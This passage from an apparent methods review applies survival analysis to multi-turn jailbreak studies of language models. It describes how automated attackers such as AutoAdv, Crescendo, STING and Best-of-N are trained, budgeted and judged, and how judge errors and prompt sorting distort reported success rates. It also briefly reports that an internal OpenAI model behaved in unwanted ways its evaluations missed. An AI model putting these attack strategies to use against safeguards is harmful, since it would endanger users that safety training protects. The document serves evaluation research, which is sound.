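|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67% | 34% | 7% | 3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 64% | 44% | 6% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71% | 68% | 23% | 8% |
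| Mistral-7B | 63% | 76% | 29% | 9% |

Training strongly favored attackers that succeeded early. Feng and colleagues divided the judge's score for each reply by the turn number and rewarded the attacker for the highest result. A full success earned 1 point at turn 1, half a point at turn 2 and a fifth of a point at turn 5. A strategy certain to succeed at turn 3 therefore earned less on average than one with a 40% chance of success at turn 1 and no chance afterward. An attacker trained this way will tend to use its strongest message first.

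During training, the average turn of first success fell by one to three turns. The reward for speed doesn't explain all of this drop, because an attacker that is getting better will also succeed sooner. Feng and colleagues tested the reward's effect by training an attacker against Qwen2.5-7B without dividing the reward by turn number. Its successes came later, and its average success rate was 90.4 percent instead of 93.0. The reward for speed therefore causes some of the early timing, but the attacker trained without it still succeeded on most prompts.

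The prompts that remained by turn 3 were harder, as Feng and colleagues point out when they compare tactics. On Llama-3.1-8B, appeals to logic succeeded 53 percent of the time and appeals to shared values 2 percent. From turn 3 onwards, the average message succeeded 7 percent of the time or less, so if the attacker mostly used shared values in those turns, much of the difference would come from the turn rather than the tactic.

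However, sorting alone can't explain the table. Mistral-7B failed on 343 of 543 prompts (63 percent) at turn 1 and on 151 of the remaining 200 (76 percent) at turn 2. That rise is more than three standard errors, and sorting cannot produce a rise if each prompt's chance of failing stays the same from turn to turn. For Qwen2.5-7B, the failure rate among the remaining prompts falls too fast. Given 383 failures at turn 1 and 108 at turn 2, the log-convexity condition would require at least 30 at turn 3, but there were only 12. The rate for Gemma-2-9B also falls too fast.

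So the chance of failure on a given prompt did change from turn to turn. The counts would be the same whether the first exchange made Mistral-7B easier to manipulate or the attacker wrote a better second message after reading the first reply.

### What else changes with the turn number

AutoAdv's opening message disguises the request, while its follow-ups are shorter and ask for more specific material. A higher hazard at turn 2 could therefore simply mean that the follow-ups work better than the opening message. The program also records wording that has succeeded on other prompts and reuses it, even between sessions. A comparison of one-turn and five-turn runs is fair only if the program had built up a comparable record before each.

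The attacker's skill can matter as much as the number of turns. In the November version, switching off one part of the program at a time lowered six-turn success against Llama-3.1-8B from 95 percent to between 78 and 89 percent. Some comparisons don't isolate the effect of turns because they also change the attacker. *M2S* (2025) cites earlier work in which experts who revised their messages by hand over several turns succeeded more than 70 percent of the time on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, while automated one-turn attacks on strong defences had single-digit success rates.

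When an attacker stops also affects the results by turn. If it stops as soon as it succeeds, the longest transcripts all come from prompts for which earlier turns failed, so reading only those makes the model seem more resistant than it is. Giving up on unpromising conversations has the opposite effect. Many programs instead return to the first turn with a new plan, so a success recorded at turn 3 may have come in the fifth conversation.

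### Fixing the turns, the budget and the judge

Zhang and colleagues measured how much these choices matter by running five published attacks on 159 HarmBench prompts. In one setting, each attack kept roughly its original rules for retries and restarts, with up to 50 exchanges with the target model. In the other, every attack had at most 10 exchanges, at most three retries per turn, and no restarts. Both settings allowed five turns. The researchers also counted successes in two ways, first by each attack's own judge and then only if three judges agreed. These are the success rates against GPT-4o:

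| Attack | Original budget, own judge | Limited budget, own judge | Limited budget, three judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 92.5% | 80.5% | 44.7% |
| X-Teaming | 87.9% | 71.7% | 59.8% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 86.8% | 79.3% | 17.6% |
| Crescendo | 74.2% | 79.3% | 67.3% |
| ActorBreaker | 64.8% | 30.8% | 19.5% |

Crescendo rises from fourth place to first. Against GPT-5, its success rate falls from 24.1 to 18.3 percent, but it moves from last place to second because the other attacks' rates fall further. Chain of Attack, which had led against GPT-5 with 81.1 percent, drops to 11.3 percent. A ranking of attacks by published success rates therefore partly reflects differences in their budgets and in how lenient their judges were.

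ActorBreaker's success rate rises from 30.8 to 64.8 percent with the larger budget, which allows five different plans instead of one but no extra turns in any conversation. Each plan starts a new conversation, and nothing carries over from the earlier ones, so they can't have weakened the model. If all prompts were equally hard, five independent plans with a 30.8 percent chance each would break 84 percent of them. The actual figure is much lower, probably because some prompts are harder than others, although the cap on exchanges may also have cut some attempts short.

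Zhang and colleagues also ran whole attacks up to 15 times, removing each prompt once an attack succeeded on it. Crescendo reached a high total within the first few runs and gained little afterwards. Its curve has a similar shape to those that other papers plot against turns, even though every run began with an empty conversation.

### Judge errors that accumulate

An attack program usually asks its judge for a verdict after every reply, and one mistaken verdict is enough to record a success. Imagine a model that never complies and a judge that wrongly flags 2 percent of its refusals. If the errors are independent, apparent success after t turns is

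1 − 0.98^t

Suppose a judge wrongly marks 2 percent of refusals as successful attacks, and its errors are independent. Even if the model refused every time, the measured success rate would be 10 percent after five turns, 18 percent after ten, and 64 percent for an automated attack with 50 exchanges.

The hazard in this case is a steady 2 percent, the same as for the hard prompts in the earlier example. When a hazard curve levels off at a couple of percent, the successes in its tail may therefore all be judge errors. Errors accumulate less if they depend on the prompt. If the judge always misreads refusals on the same 2 percent of prompts and no others, apparent success stays at 2 percent however long the conversation lasts.

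Missed failures cause a different distortion, because they can make sudden failures look gradual. Suppose 40 of 100 conversations fail at turn 1 and none fail later, but the judge misses half of the harmful replies. If the model keeps complying, the judge will record 20 first failures at turn 1, 10 at turn 2 and 5 at turn 3.

A judge's error rate can be well above 2 percent. When Song and colleagues had people check verdicts on MultiBreak, they found that the judge Llama Guard had wrongly flagged 2.4 percent of the harmless outcomes from Llama-3.1-8B, 18 percent of those from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and 60 percent of those from a small DeepSeek model. On the DeepSeek model, Llama Guard counted 83 percent of attacks as successful, while GPT-4o-mini counted 27 percent. These error rates come from the benchmark's scripted attacks, so they may not apply to each turn of an adaptive attack.

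The scoring rule can also count a refusal as a jailbreak. The November version of AutoAdv adds ratings from 1 to 5 for how convincing and how specific a reply is, gives 5 more points if the reply isn't a refusal, and divides the total by 15. Any score above 0.5 counts as a success, so a refusal rated 4 on both scales passes with 0.53.

An evaluator can estimate the effect of false alarms by running the judge, turn by turn, on conversations that people have confirmed contain no failure. The hazard measured in a real attack has to exceed the apparent hazard in those conversations. The evaluator needs a separate estimate for each turn because a judge that reads the whole transcript may make more mistakes on long ones.

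### Long conversations outside the laboratory

Developers have also reported trouble with long conversations in ordinary use. According to the news site AllMind, OpenAI acknowledged on 26 August 2025 that its safeguards can be less reliable in long interactions. The company published the statement on the day of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide. The press report *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is "helping people when they need it most"* quotes the company's warning that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as the exchange grows. In OpenAI's example, ChatGPT might correctly point to a suicide hotline when someone first mentions intent, but give an answer that violates its safeguards after many messages over a long period.

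This claim compares the same conversation early and late, so it's closer to duration dependence than anything a cumulative success rate can show. The company that made it can see its own model's conversations and had little to gain from the admission. But the quoted warning doesn't quantify the effect, and in a real conversation the user's messages also change as it gets longer.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes safety updates for cases where signs of risk emerge gradually. A model can fail in these cases without becoming easier to manipulate, if it evaluates each message separately and misses what they mean together. The remedy would then be to make better use of the earlier messages, whereas resetting the conversation would remove the evidence of risk they contain.

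In July 2026 OpenAI reported that an internal model built to work alone for very long periods had behaved in unwanted ways that its existing evaluations had not captured. The company paused access to the model, then restored it after writing new evaluations and strengthening the safeguards. Here too, longer runs give faults more opportunities to appear. A fault with a constant one-in-a-thousand chance per step will appear in about 63 percent of thousand-step runs, but rarely in a short test.

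In a deployed model, the failure rate can rise with message number even if the model stays equally reliable, because users decide how long a conversation lasts. Suppose that 2 percent of 100,000 conversations involve a risky subject and have a constant 1 percent chance of failure per turn, while the others never fail. After each turn, 20 percent of the ordinary conversations end, compared with 5 percent of the risky ones, because people in distress or with a fixed aim tend to stay. After 20 turns, about 1,130 ordinary conversations and 590 risky ones remain. The risky share has grown from 2 to 34 percent, so the overall failure rate per turn is 17 times what it was at the start.

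Sorting usually lowers the hazard in benchmarks. Among real users it can raise the hazard, as here, or lower it, if people leave once they get what they want. So a rising or falling curve in such logs would not show what a long conversation does to the model. The logs can still help decide where to look for harm, since a failure at message 200 does the same damage whatever caused it.

To test whether a long history makes failures more likely, a developer could randomly choose some of the conversations that reach, say, 50 messages and shorten the history the model sees from then on. The two groups would have a similar mix of users, so the developer could compare the share of conversations in each that later fail, keeping those that end early in the total. Users might react to the shorter history by leaving sooner or repeating themselves, so the difference would include the effects of those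 reactions as well as the effect of history on the model's next reply.

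## Survival models fitted to conversations with language models

Survival models relate the turn of each failure to what came before it, so they can reveal more than cumulative success rates. Some papers report only the survival curve. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026), which trains models that handle both images and text, counts a failure at the first of ten turns where a reply scores below 2 on a safety scale from −3 to 3. The trained models have higher survival rates than the untrained ones throughout the benchmark, and the paper describes their failures as shifting toward later turns. But the same shift would appear if training had cut the hazard, the chance of failing at a given turn after no earlier failure, by the same proportion at every turn. Regression models also estimate which features of a conversation make failure more likely.

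### Eight challenges to a correct answer

Li and colleagues put 700 questions from 39 academic subjects to nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, then challenged each answer with follow-ups. A conversation ended at the first wrong answer or after the eighth follow-up. The researchers kept only conversations whose first answer was correct, which left 36,951 turns.

The follow-ups came from eight templates. One is just "Are you sure?", another calls the answer stupid, and two propose a specific wrong answer. Li and colleagues do not report the order of the templates or whether it varied at random. If turn 7 always had the same kind of message, no analysis could separate the effect of the message from the effect of the turn.

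They do not report the number of failures at each turn either, but they do report the average turn of failure in a test of their warning system. Of 140 held-out conversations, 88 failed, at turn 5.7 on average. If each question's chance of failure stayed the same from turn to turn, the expected number of failures could never rise from one turn to the next, so the average failure within eight turns would come at turn 4.5 or earlier. The observed average is about five standard errors later than that. Something therefore raised the hazard in later turns, perhaps accumulated pressure or a fixed order with the most persuasive messages near the end.

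It is unclear how well these 140 conversations represent the rest. The 36,951 turns must come from more than 4,100 conversations, since each has at most nine exchanges, so the fifth that Li and colleagues set aside for testing should contain more than 800. The test may have covered only one conversation per question, since 140 is exactly a fifth of the number of questions.

### Why long conversations accumulate drift

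The headline finding concerns what Li and colleagues call semantic drift. They convert each user message into a vector that represents its meaning, and measure how far it lies from the previous message. Cumulative drift is the sum of these distances up to the current turn:

D_cum(t) = D(2) + D(3) + … + D(t)

They use three kinds of model to relate drift to failure. A Cox model multiplies an unrestricted baseline hazard by a factor that depends on the covariates. An accelerated failure time (AFT) model lets the covariates stretch or shrink the time to failure. A random survival forest uses many decision trees to sort conversations into groups with different survival curves. None of the models includes a frailty term.

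In both the Cox and AFT models, an abrupt change from one message to the next is associated with earlier failure, with a hazard ratio of about 4.7 for GPT-4o. Cumulative drift seems to be associated with later failure, with survival times in the AFT model 1.4 to 2.6 times as long, depending on the language model. Li and colleagues call cumulative drift "genuinely protective" and suggest that language models adapt as a conversation goes on.

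The topic of these conversations hardly changes, however. A large jump means that two consecutive messages used dissimilar templates, such as an insult followed by a specific wrong answer. The analysis includes message length but not the template, so the apparent harm from abrupt drift may come from the kinds of message that tend to follow a jump.

A more basic problem with the evidence for protection is that the AFT model's summary figures depend on how long the conversation lasted. The Cox model uses the running total at each turn, but the AFT model uses one set of figures for the whole conversation. If every message adds 0.5, the total after t turns is 0.5(t − 1) and the average of the running totals is 0.25(t − 1). Both are larger for conversations that survive longer, even if drift has no effect.

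The bias can even make harmful drift look protective. Suppose that 100 conversations gain 0.2 of drift with each message after the first and have a hazard of 10 percent per turn, while another 100 gain 0.4 and have a hazard of 20 percent. After eight turns, 43 percent of the first group and 17 percent of the second have survived, so faster drift goes with more failures. But of the 89 or so conversations across both groups with a total drift of at least 1.4, 67 percent survived. The other 111 all failed before they could accumulate that much drift.

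Li and colleagues argue that the protective effect is not a statistical artefact because the Cox and AFT results agree. The AFT result would tend to come out this way even if the effect were an artefact, so it adds little support. Li and colleagues do not say which form of the drift figures the random forests used, though such models also normally take one set per conversation.

### Drift that a conversation has already survived

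The Cox model compares conversations at the same turn, so their eventual length does not bias it in this way. Sorting can still make past drift look protective. In the two-type example, each message has a 40 percent chance of success on easy prompts and a 2 percent chance on hard ones. Suppose that a random half of the conversations get an abrupt message at turn 2 that doubles both chances, and that all remaining conversations get an ordinary message at turn 3. The hazard at turn 3 is then 12.4 percent among conversations without the abrupt message and 6.3 percent among those with it. The hazards differ because the abrupt message removed more of the easy prompts, even though no language model adapted. A Cox model that includes past drift would nevertheless estimate that past drift halves the later hazard.

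Li and colleagues include subject, difficulty band and model identity in their analysis. These account for some of the differences between questions, but they can't capture everything that makes a model abandon its answer to one college-level physics question more easily than another. A model might still adapt during a conversation, for example by treating repeated and inconsistent objections as a reason to hold firm. Showing this would require comparing the same question under different conversation histories, with early failures still counted.

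One passage in the study also seems to contradict the reading that cumulative drift is protective. Li and colleagues call conversations in the top quarter of cumulative drift high-risk and report that they survived a median of 4.2 turns, compared with at least 7.8 in the low-risk group. But the medians change with the statistical model, which suggests that the groups were based on each statistical model's predicted risk rather than on drift.

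Whole-conversation figures could also make the warning system look more accurate than it is. It flagged 76 percent of the failing conversations before they failed and only 19 percent of the others. If the AFT model calculated the risk at turn 3 from drift over the entire conversation, the warning used messages that nobody had sent yet. Li and colleagues do not say that they recalculated the figures at each turn, as a monitor in real use would have to.

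The AFT models' forecasts for late turns are also suspiciously good. The Brier score is the average squared error of a forecast probability, so a forecaster who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. At turn 8, the AFT models with a log-normal distribution scored 0.000, while the Cox models scored about 0.45. Li and colleagues attribute the AFT models' advantage to a better match with accelerating risk. Another possible explanation is that the calculation left out the censored conversations. Every remaining conversation would then have failed by turn 8, and a model could get a perfect score by predicting that they all fail.

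### Counting attack plans instead of turns

*Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) uses a testing program, STING, that tries to get AI agents to carry out 44 harmful tasks, each worded in four ways. STING follows a plan with several stages for up to ten turns. If the plan fails, it tries another, up to ten in all. The study measures time in plans rather than turns, and a task is censored if all ten plans fail. Each plan starts with an empty conversation, so the conversation's history cannot explain a change in hazard between plans.

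Later plans add fairly little. AgentHarm, the collection of tasks that STING uses, scores how much of a task an agent completed, and Talokar and colleagues keep the best score over all plans tried. This score rises from 67.8 percent with five plans to 72.7 percent with ten for Qwen3-Next, and from 29.7 to 34.1 percent for GPT-5.1. The remaining tasks may be harder, and the planning model, which writes all ten plans at once, may also put its best plans first.

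To compare languages, Talokar and colleagues fitted a Cox model stratified by harmful intent:

h(s | intent i, language x) = h_i(s) · exp(β′x)

Here s is the plan number and h_i(s) is a separate, unrestricted baseline for each intent. When a plan succeeds in one language, the model compares that language only with others in which the same intent had also survived until then. These languages share the same baseline, so it cancels out.

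The two-type example shows what this removes. Suppose another language halves the chance of success on every intent, from 40 to 20 percent on the easy ones and from 2 to 1 percent on the hard ones. If the analyst pools all intents, the hazards are as follows.

| Plan | Hazard in English | Hazard in the other language | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.210 | 0.105 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.164 | 0.095 | 0.58 |
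| 3 | 0.124 | 0.085 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 0.091 | 0.076 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 0.067 | 0.067 | 1.00 |

By the fifth plan, the other language seems to offer no protection because more of its easy intents are still unbroken. A stratified model estimates the ratio within each intent, which is 0.50 throughout. STING also used the same English plans in every language, so plan 3 for a given task was the same in Hindi as in French. Comparing languages within intents at the same plan number therefore removes differences between plans too.

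Li and colleagues found that the effect of abrupt drift on the hazard was not constant over turns, and inferred that adversarial pressure changes the risk as a conversation progresses. The table suggests another explanation, since unobserved differences between questions can make a constant effect look as if it changes.

Talokar and colleagues estimated 18 hazard ratios, one for each of six languages in each of three models. Five of the 95 percent intervals exclude 1, compared with about one expected by chance. Gemini 3 Flash was easier to break in French, Ukrainian and Urdu than in English, while Qwen3-Next was harder to break in Hindi and Telugu. The interval for Telugu runs from 0.44 to 0.74. Much of the difference for Qwen3-Next comes from imperfect tool use rather than refusals. Talokar and colleagues found that in Hindi and Telugu it often called the right tools but didn't use them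 well enough to achieve the attacker's aim, so the plan did not count as a success.

The baseline hazard cancels out, so the model cannot explain the baseline's shape. If later plans were weaker, the hazard for an intent could fall from plan to plan without changing the hazard ratios between languages. Measuring time in turns instead of plans would not show whether a conversation weakens the agent either. A plan succeeds only when the agent has completed every stage, so the hazard within a plan must be zero for the first few turns and then jump.

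### Agents told to wait

Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, studied a setting without an attacker. They adapted the marshmallow test, in which a child can eat one treat now or wait and get two. At each of 20 steps, a language model chose between "I wait" and "I eat the marshmallow", and eating ended the run. The rules set the wait at 20 minutes, and each new message gave the number of minutes that had passed.

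The researchers ran 84,540 of these episodes with eight models. They varied the agent's age, its craving for marshmallows, whether it could see what other agents did, and whether it had to question itself before deciding, which gave 64 conditions per model. They then fitted a turn-by-turn logit with a separate effect for every minute but no frailty term.

6.2 percent of agents ate at the first minute and 17.6 percent ate at some point, so the average hazard after the first minute was about 0.7 percent per minute. Fixed differences between runs could easily produce this early spike. If 5.5 percent of runs always ended at the first minute and the rest had a constant hazard of 0.7 percent per minute, the totals would be nearly the same. The pooled data do contain large differences, since the odds of eating at a given minute were 8.7 times as high for an agent playing a child as for one playing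 an adult.

Removing the personas flattened the hazard, as expected if some personas fail sooner than others. But removing all of them also brought survival close to 100 percent, and with almost no failures any hazard curve would look flat. A better check is to look within a single combination of model and condition, of which there are 512 with about 165 runs each. Within one combination, agents that cannot see each other all start from the same text, so differences between prompts could not explain a spike that persisted there. Such a spike might instead occur because the agent's first "I wait" stays in the context and makes waiting again more likely, or because the runs split early by chance into firm and hesitant ones.

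Bogdanov and colleagues describe the hazards of GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku as nearly flat. The evidence for GPT-4o-mini is weak because it consists of only 15 failures with a classified reason in roughly 10,000 runs. The researchers also classify Qwen3-235B inconsistently, listing it among the nearly flat models in one part of the paper and using it as an example of an early spike in another.

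Llama-3.1-8B and Devstral Small have a second peak between minutes 14 and 19. No mix of constant hazards can produce that rise, so the hazard must have changed during at least some runs.

If an agent understands the rules, knowing when the wait will end should make it less likely to give up at minute 17, when the second marshmallow is only three minutes away, than at minute 2. The announced end could still raise the late hazard if agents misunderstand it. An agent that believes the wait is over and wants its reward has only two permitted answers, and the natural one counts as a failure.

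The reasons agents gave offer some support for this, since confusion about the rules appears mainly in late failures. But if those reasons are accurate, it can't be the main explanation, because fatigue, craving and weighing costs against benefits together account for 78 percent of the reasons given in the last six minutes. Stated reasons may not reflect what caused the choice, though, and Bogdanov and colleagues acknowledge that the running count of minutes makes it more natural for agents to mention fatigue. Announcing waits of 10, 20 and 40 minutes would help to separate the effect of the deadline from that of the conversation's length. If the late peak moved with the announced end, the deadline would be responsible, but if it stayed around minute 15, the length of the conversation would be the more likely cause. Another version could leave out the minute count.

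The study also contains a clear case of sorting. Bogdanov and colleagues tracked the share of an agent's peers that had already eaten. This share can never fall for any one agent, yet its average among the surviving agents fell in some conditions. They explain that agents who saw many peers eat were more likely to eat and so drop out of the average. This could happen without imitation if some groups had personas that made everyone likely to eat. Those groups would lose most of their members early, and the survivors would come mainly from groups where few had eaten. Being able to see peers had almost no effect on the hazard overall, which fits this explanation.

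### What a refit would require

In the data of Li and colleagues, nine models answered the same questions, so an analyst could add a random effect for each question and estimate it from how often different models failed on that question. The data would need a row for every turn, with the question, model, template and outcome, and the template order would need to have varied. The analyst should measure drift by the size of the current jump, include past jumps as separate variables, and leave out any totals that use later turns. A question effect shared by all nine models would still miss weaknesses specific to one model, and estimating those would require several conversations for each pair of question and model.

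For STING, Talokar and colleagues would need to keep the program running after a success. If it ran all ten plans on every task in random order, each position from first to tenth would have the same mix of tasks, so sorting could not affect the success rate by position. If they also recorded the plans' original numbers, they could compare the plans that the planning model wrote first with those it wrote last.

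The waiting study could be reanalyzed without new runs. Its regression gives all eight models the same minute-by-minute pattern on the log-odds scale, although Bogdanov and colleagues conclude that the patterns differ. A new regression could give each model its own pattern and include a random effect for each of the 512 cells. The average cell has only about 29 failures spread over 20 minutes, so the analysis would have to pool information across cells to estimate how the hazard changes within them.

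### When the budget decides where a conversation ends

All three studies stop at a limit fixed in advance, a kind of censoring that does not bias the estimated hazard. A limit on the total number of queries can bias it if the analyst plots success by turn. The restricted tests by Zhang and colleagues, for example, allowed ten exchanges for five turns. An attack that needs two retries at every turn runs out of exchanges during the fourth turn, while one that meets no refusals reaches the fifth. The conversations cut short are the ones in which the model resisted most, so the estimated hazard at turn 5 is too high. Counting exchanges instead of turns avoids this, because the limit is then the same for every conversation.

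Attackers and evaluators with little money may also choose which conversations to continue. In the two-type example, about 58 of 100 conversations reach turn 4, 11 on easy prompts and 47 on hard ones, and the hazard is 9.1 percent. Suppose the model's replies sound more hesitant on the easy prompts, so the evaluator continues all of those conversations but only a random quarter of the others. The observed hazard rises to 20 percent. Counting each continued conversation on a hard prompt four times brings it back to 9.1 percent. This correction, called inverse-probability weighting, requires the evaluator to record each conversation's chance of being continued.

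*How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (Lotan, Feldman and Romano, 2026) describes an evaluation designed to meet the condition that Kaplan and Meier asked readers to scrutinise. It follows *How Many Iterations to Jailbreak?* (Feldman and Romano, 2026), which is about dividing a budget among multi-turn tests. For each task, Lotan and colleagues predict an upper limit on the number of interactions an agent will need, then decide at random, with a known probability, whether to run the agent up to that limit. Given what is already known about the task, this decision does not depend on when the agent would succeed. They tested the method on useful work such as fixing software, but note that the event being timed could equally be unsafe behaviour.

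The probability of continuing a conversation must not become too small. If an evaluator continues only one in a hundred conversations of some kind, a single failure among them counts as a hundred. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (Davidov, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) uses similar weights to predict how many replies a model can generate for a prompt before an unsafe one appears. Large weights make the paper's error estimates less stable and weaken its statistical guarantee, so its method caps them when dividing the budget.

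Weighting cannot recover what happens beyond the longest run, and extrapolation is risky. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) reports up to 100 fresh attempts per prompt, with success still rising at the end. A mixture model that assumed some prompts never give way did not reproduce even the observed results, so the researchers drew no conclusion about what more attempts would show.

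## Repeating a prompt in fresh conversations

The simplest way to measure how much prompts differ is to try each one repeatedly in fresh conversations. The model has no record of earlier attempts, so the tenth attempt on a prompt has exactly the same chance of success as the first. If the hazard across all prompts (the success rate among those that have not yet succeeded) still falls from attempt to attempt, the cause must be sorting, meaning that the easier prompts tend to succeed early and leave the harder ones.

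A prompt's chance of success stays constant across fresh conversations only if the model, the sampling settings and the judge don't change and the service carries no memories between conversations. Judge errors raise the measured chance but keep it constant, because they are as likely at the tenth attempt as at the first.

### Ten attempts at sixty prompts

Topol (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Safety Degradation Under Repeated Attacks Using Survival Analysis*, sent 60 HarmBench prompts to three small open models, repeating each message word for word until the model complied at least in part or ten attempts had failed. For Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini, 57 percent of prompts had not succeeded after five attempts and 48 percent after ten. The survival figures for each category give the counts behind these percentages:

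| Category | Prompts | Successes in attempts 1–5 | Prompts left | Successes in attempts 6–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 20 | 15 | 5 | 1 |
| General harm | 20 | 7 | 13 | 3 |
| Illegal activities | 20 | 4 | 16 | 1 |
| All | 60 | 26 | 34 | 5 |

The average hazard, or the chance that a so far unsuccessful prompt would succeed on its next attempt, was 10.7 percent over the first five attempts and 3.1 percent over the next five. Within the first five attempts, 43 percent of prompts succeeded, and 15 percent of the remaining prompts succeeded within the next five, a gap of about three standard errors.

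Wide differences between prompts are enough to explain this, even if each prompt's chance of success stays the same on every attempt. If those chances follow a beta distribution with parameters 0.23 and 0.78, 57 percent of prompts should still not have succeeded after five attempts, and 49 percent after ten. The fit also implies that half of the successes within ten attempts come by the second attempt, which matches the median Topol reports. Under this distribution, about a third of the prompts have less than a 1 percent chance per attempt, and a fifth have more than a 50 percent chance. The pooled hazard, which is the chance that a prompt that has not yet succeeded will do so on the next attempt, falls from 23 percent on the first attempt to 2 percent on the tenth, although each prompt's own chance is unchanged.

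However, the data don't establish exactly how the chance of giving way varies across prompts. They fit equally well if Phi-3 Mini never gives way on 46 percent of the prompts and has a 28 percent chance per attempt of giving way on each of the others. In that case, 46 percent of prompts would still have failed after 100 attempts, compared with 29 percent under the beta distribution.

Subject matter accounts for only some of the differences. If every prompt in a category had the same chance of success, estimated from the first five attempts, 11 or 12 of the remaining 34 prompts should have succeeded in attempts 6 to 10. Only five did, so prompts within the same category probably differ a good deal too.

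Topol instead describes attempts 1 to 6 on Phi-3 Mini as a "vulnerability window" in which "safety guardrails weaken", and suggests closer monitoring or context resets during it. But if every attempt starts a new conversation, the context is already reset each time, and there is no earlier pressure to weaken the guardrails. Topol also suggests that a model with a rapidly falling hazard may suit brief interactions. Fresh attempts can't support that advice either, because they don't vary the length of an interaction.

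This argument depends on each attempt starting afresh. The paper's protocol opens a new context "for each model and prompt", then sends the message, judges the reply and repeats up to ten times, but the paper doesn't specify whether each repeat also opens a new context. Topol describes the setting as single-turn and justifies the repeats by the randomness of model output, which both suggest that it does. If the repeats shared a conversation, the model's earlier refusals, still in context, could also have made the hazard fall. Even then, the data would give no sign of weakening guardrails.

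The two other models gave way on too few prompts for their curves to be informative. Llama 3.2 3B failed on five prompts in the first five attempts and one in the next five, and Qwen3-4B failed on two in each block. Topol calls both hazards largely constant and compares the models' median times to jailbreak on misinformation. These are 1 for Phi-3 Mini, 7 for Llama and 8 for Qwen, but they leave out the prompts that never succeeded, so Llama's median comes from a single prompt and Qwen's from three. Some of the failures may also be misjudged, since the judge's labels differed from human labels on 17 percent of a separate set of 749 cases.

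### From easy prompts to a power law

The pattern is more regular over thousands of attempts than over ten. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) described an attack that repeats a request up to 10,000 times, with small random changes to its text each time. The changes are drawn from the same distribution at every attempt, so each prompt's chance of success stays constant. Yet for most models, the negative logarithm of the average success rate fell roughly as a power of the number of attempts. Once most prompts have succeeded, this quantity is close to the share that have not.

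Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) showed in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* that the failure rate averaged over prompts can follow a power law if enough prompts have an extremely small chance of success, even though the failure rate for each prompt falls exponentially. If a prompt succeeds with probability p on each attempt, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, which falls much faster than any power law as k grows.

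The derivation starts from the density of p across prompts, meaning how thickly the prompts are spread around each value. Suppose that near zero it behaves like

f(p) ≈ C · p^(a − 1)

where C and a are positive constants. After many attempts, almost every prompt with a chance well above 1/k has succeeded, so only very small values of p still matter. For these, (1 − p)^k is close to e^(−kp), and the share of prompts left is

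S(k) ≈ ∫ C · p^(a − 1) · e^(−kp) dp

Substituting u = kp turns p^(a − 1) dp into k^(−a) · u^(a − 1) du. The factor k^(−a) comes out of the integral, leaving

S(k) ≈ C · Γ(a) · k^(−a)

where Γ(a), the gamma function, is the integral of u^(a − 1) · e^(−u) and doesn't depend on k. The exponent a therefore depends only on how the hardest prompts are distributed. Schaeffer and colleagues also proved the converse, that under mild conditions a power law with exponent a requires this density near zero.

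The same calculation gives the hazard. Among the prompts left after k attempts, the density of p is proportional to p^(a − 1) · e^(−kp), a gamma distribution with mean a/k and variance a/k². The hazard is the average chance among the prompts at risk, so

h(k) ≈ a/k

It drops to a tenth of its value between 100 and 1,000 attempts. The beta-geometric hazard falls in the same way at large k, with a as the beta distribution's first parameter.

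The curve depends on how the chances are spread across prompts. If they are spread evenly from zero upward, a is 1. If every prompt has at least some minimum chance above zero, the share of prompts left eventually falls exponentially, so there is no power law.

### What the jailbreaking data contain

Schaeffer and colleagues fitted power laws to the Best-of-N results for 159 HarmBench prompts. Their fitted constants imply these success rates:

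| Model | Exponent a | Success after 100 attempts | Success after 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.492 | 69% | 96% |
| Claude Opus | 0.448 | 72% | 96% |
| GPT-4o | 0.395 | 55% | 91% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.312 | 44% | 82% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.303 | 22% | 69% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.256 | 14% | 55% |

For GPT-4o, the implied hazard falls from about 0.3 percent per attempt after 100 attempts to 0.004 percent after 10,000. If the attempts had been turns of one conversation, an analyst might have mistaken this fall for a more than 70-fold rise in the model's resistance.

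Llama 3 8B was an exception. Its curve fell faster than any power law, and the attack broke every prompt within the permitted attempts. Schaeffer and colleagues explain that a power law requires a long tail of prompts on which each attempt has only a tiny chance of success, and Llama 3 8B had no such tail.

They also report confirming that each prompt's own curve falls exponentially, but this is a weak test. They calculated each curve from the prompt's total successes and attempts, ignoring the order of the successes. The formula gives a nearly exponential curve from any such totals, even if the success rate drifted during the run. The way the experiment was run is the reason to believe that each prompt's chance of success was constant. A real check would compare early attempts with late ones on the same prompt.

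The Best-of-N records don't allow that check, because sampling on each prompt stopped after the first success. Attempts were also made in batches of 60 rather than one after another. Stopping early makes hard prompts look easier than they are. If a prompt's true chance of success is 0.1 percent, running batches of 60 until one contains a success, then dividing successes by attempts, gives an average estimate of about 0.3 percent. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect this sampling procedure is why two ways of estimating the exponent agreed less well here than on mathematics problems, which each got 10,000 attempts.

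*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* provides separate evidence that the differences between prompts persist. It ranked prompts by the number of attempts each one needed and compared the rankings across models. The rank correlations were typically 0.6 to 0.8, so a request that is hard to get past one model tends to be hard to get past others. The number of attempts before a first success depends partly on luck, so the correlation in true difficulty is probably higher. One model with an unusual defence, which interrupts harmful processing inside the network, had correlations of only 0.3 to 0.5 with the rest. Difficulty therefore depends on both the request and the model.

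### Forecasting from a hundred attempts

If each prompt's chance is constant, early attempts should predict later ones. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, tested this with several attacks. They made 100 attempts per prompt, fitted a beta distribution to the counts of successes, and used its first parameter to extrapolate:

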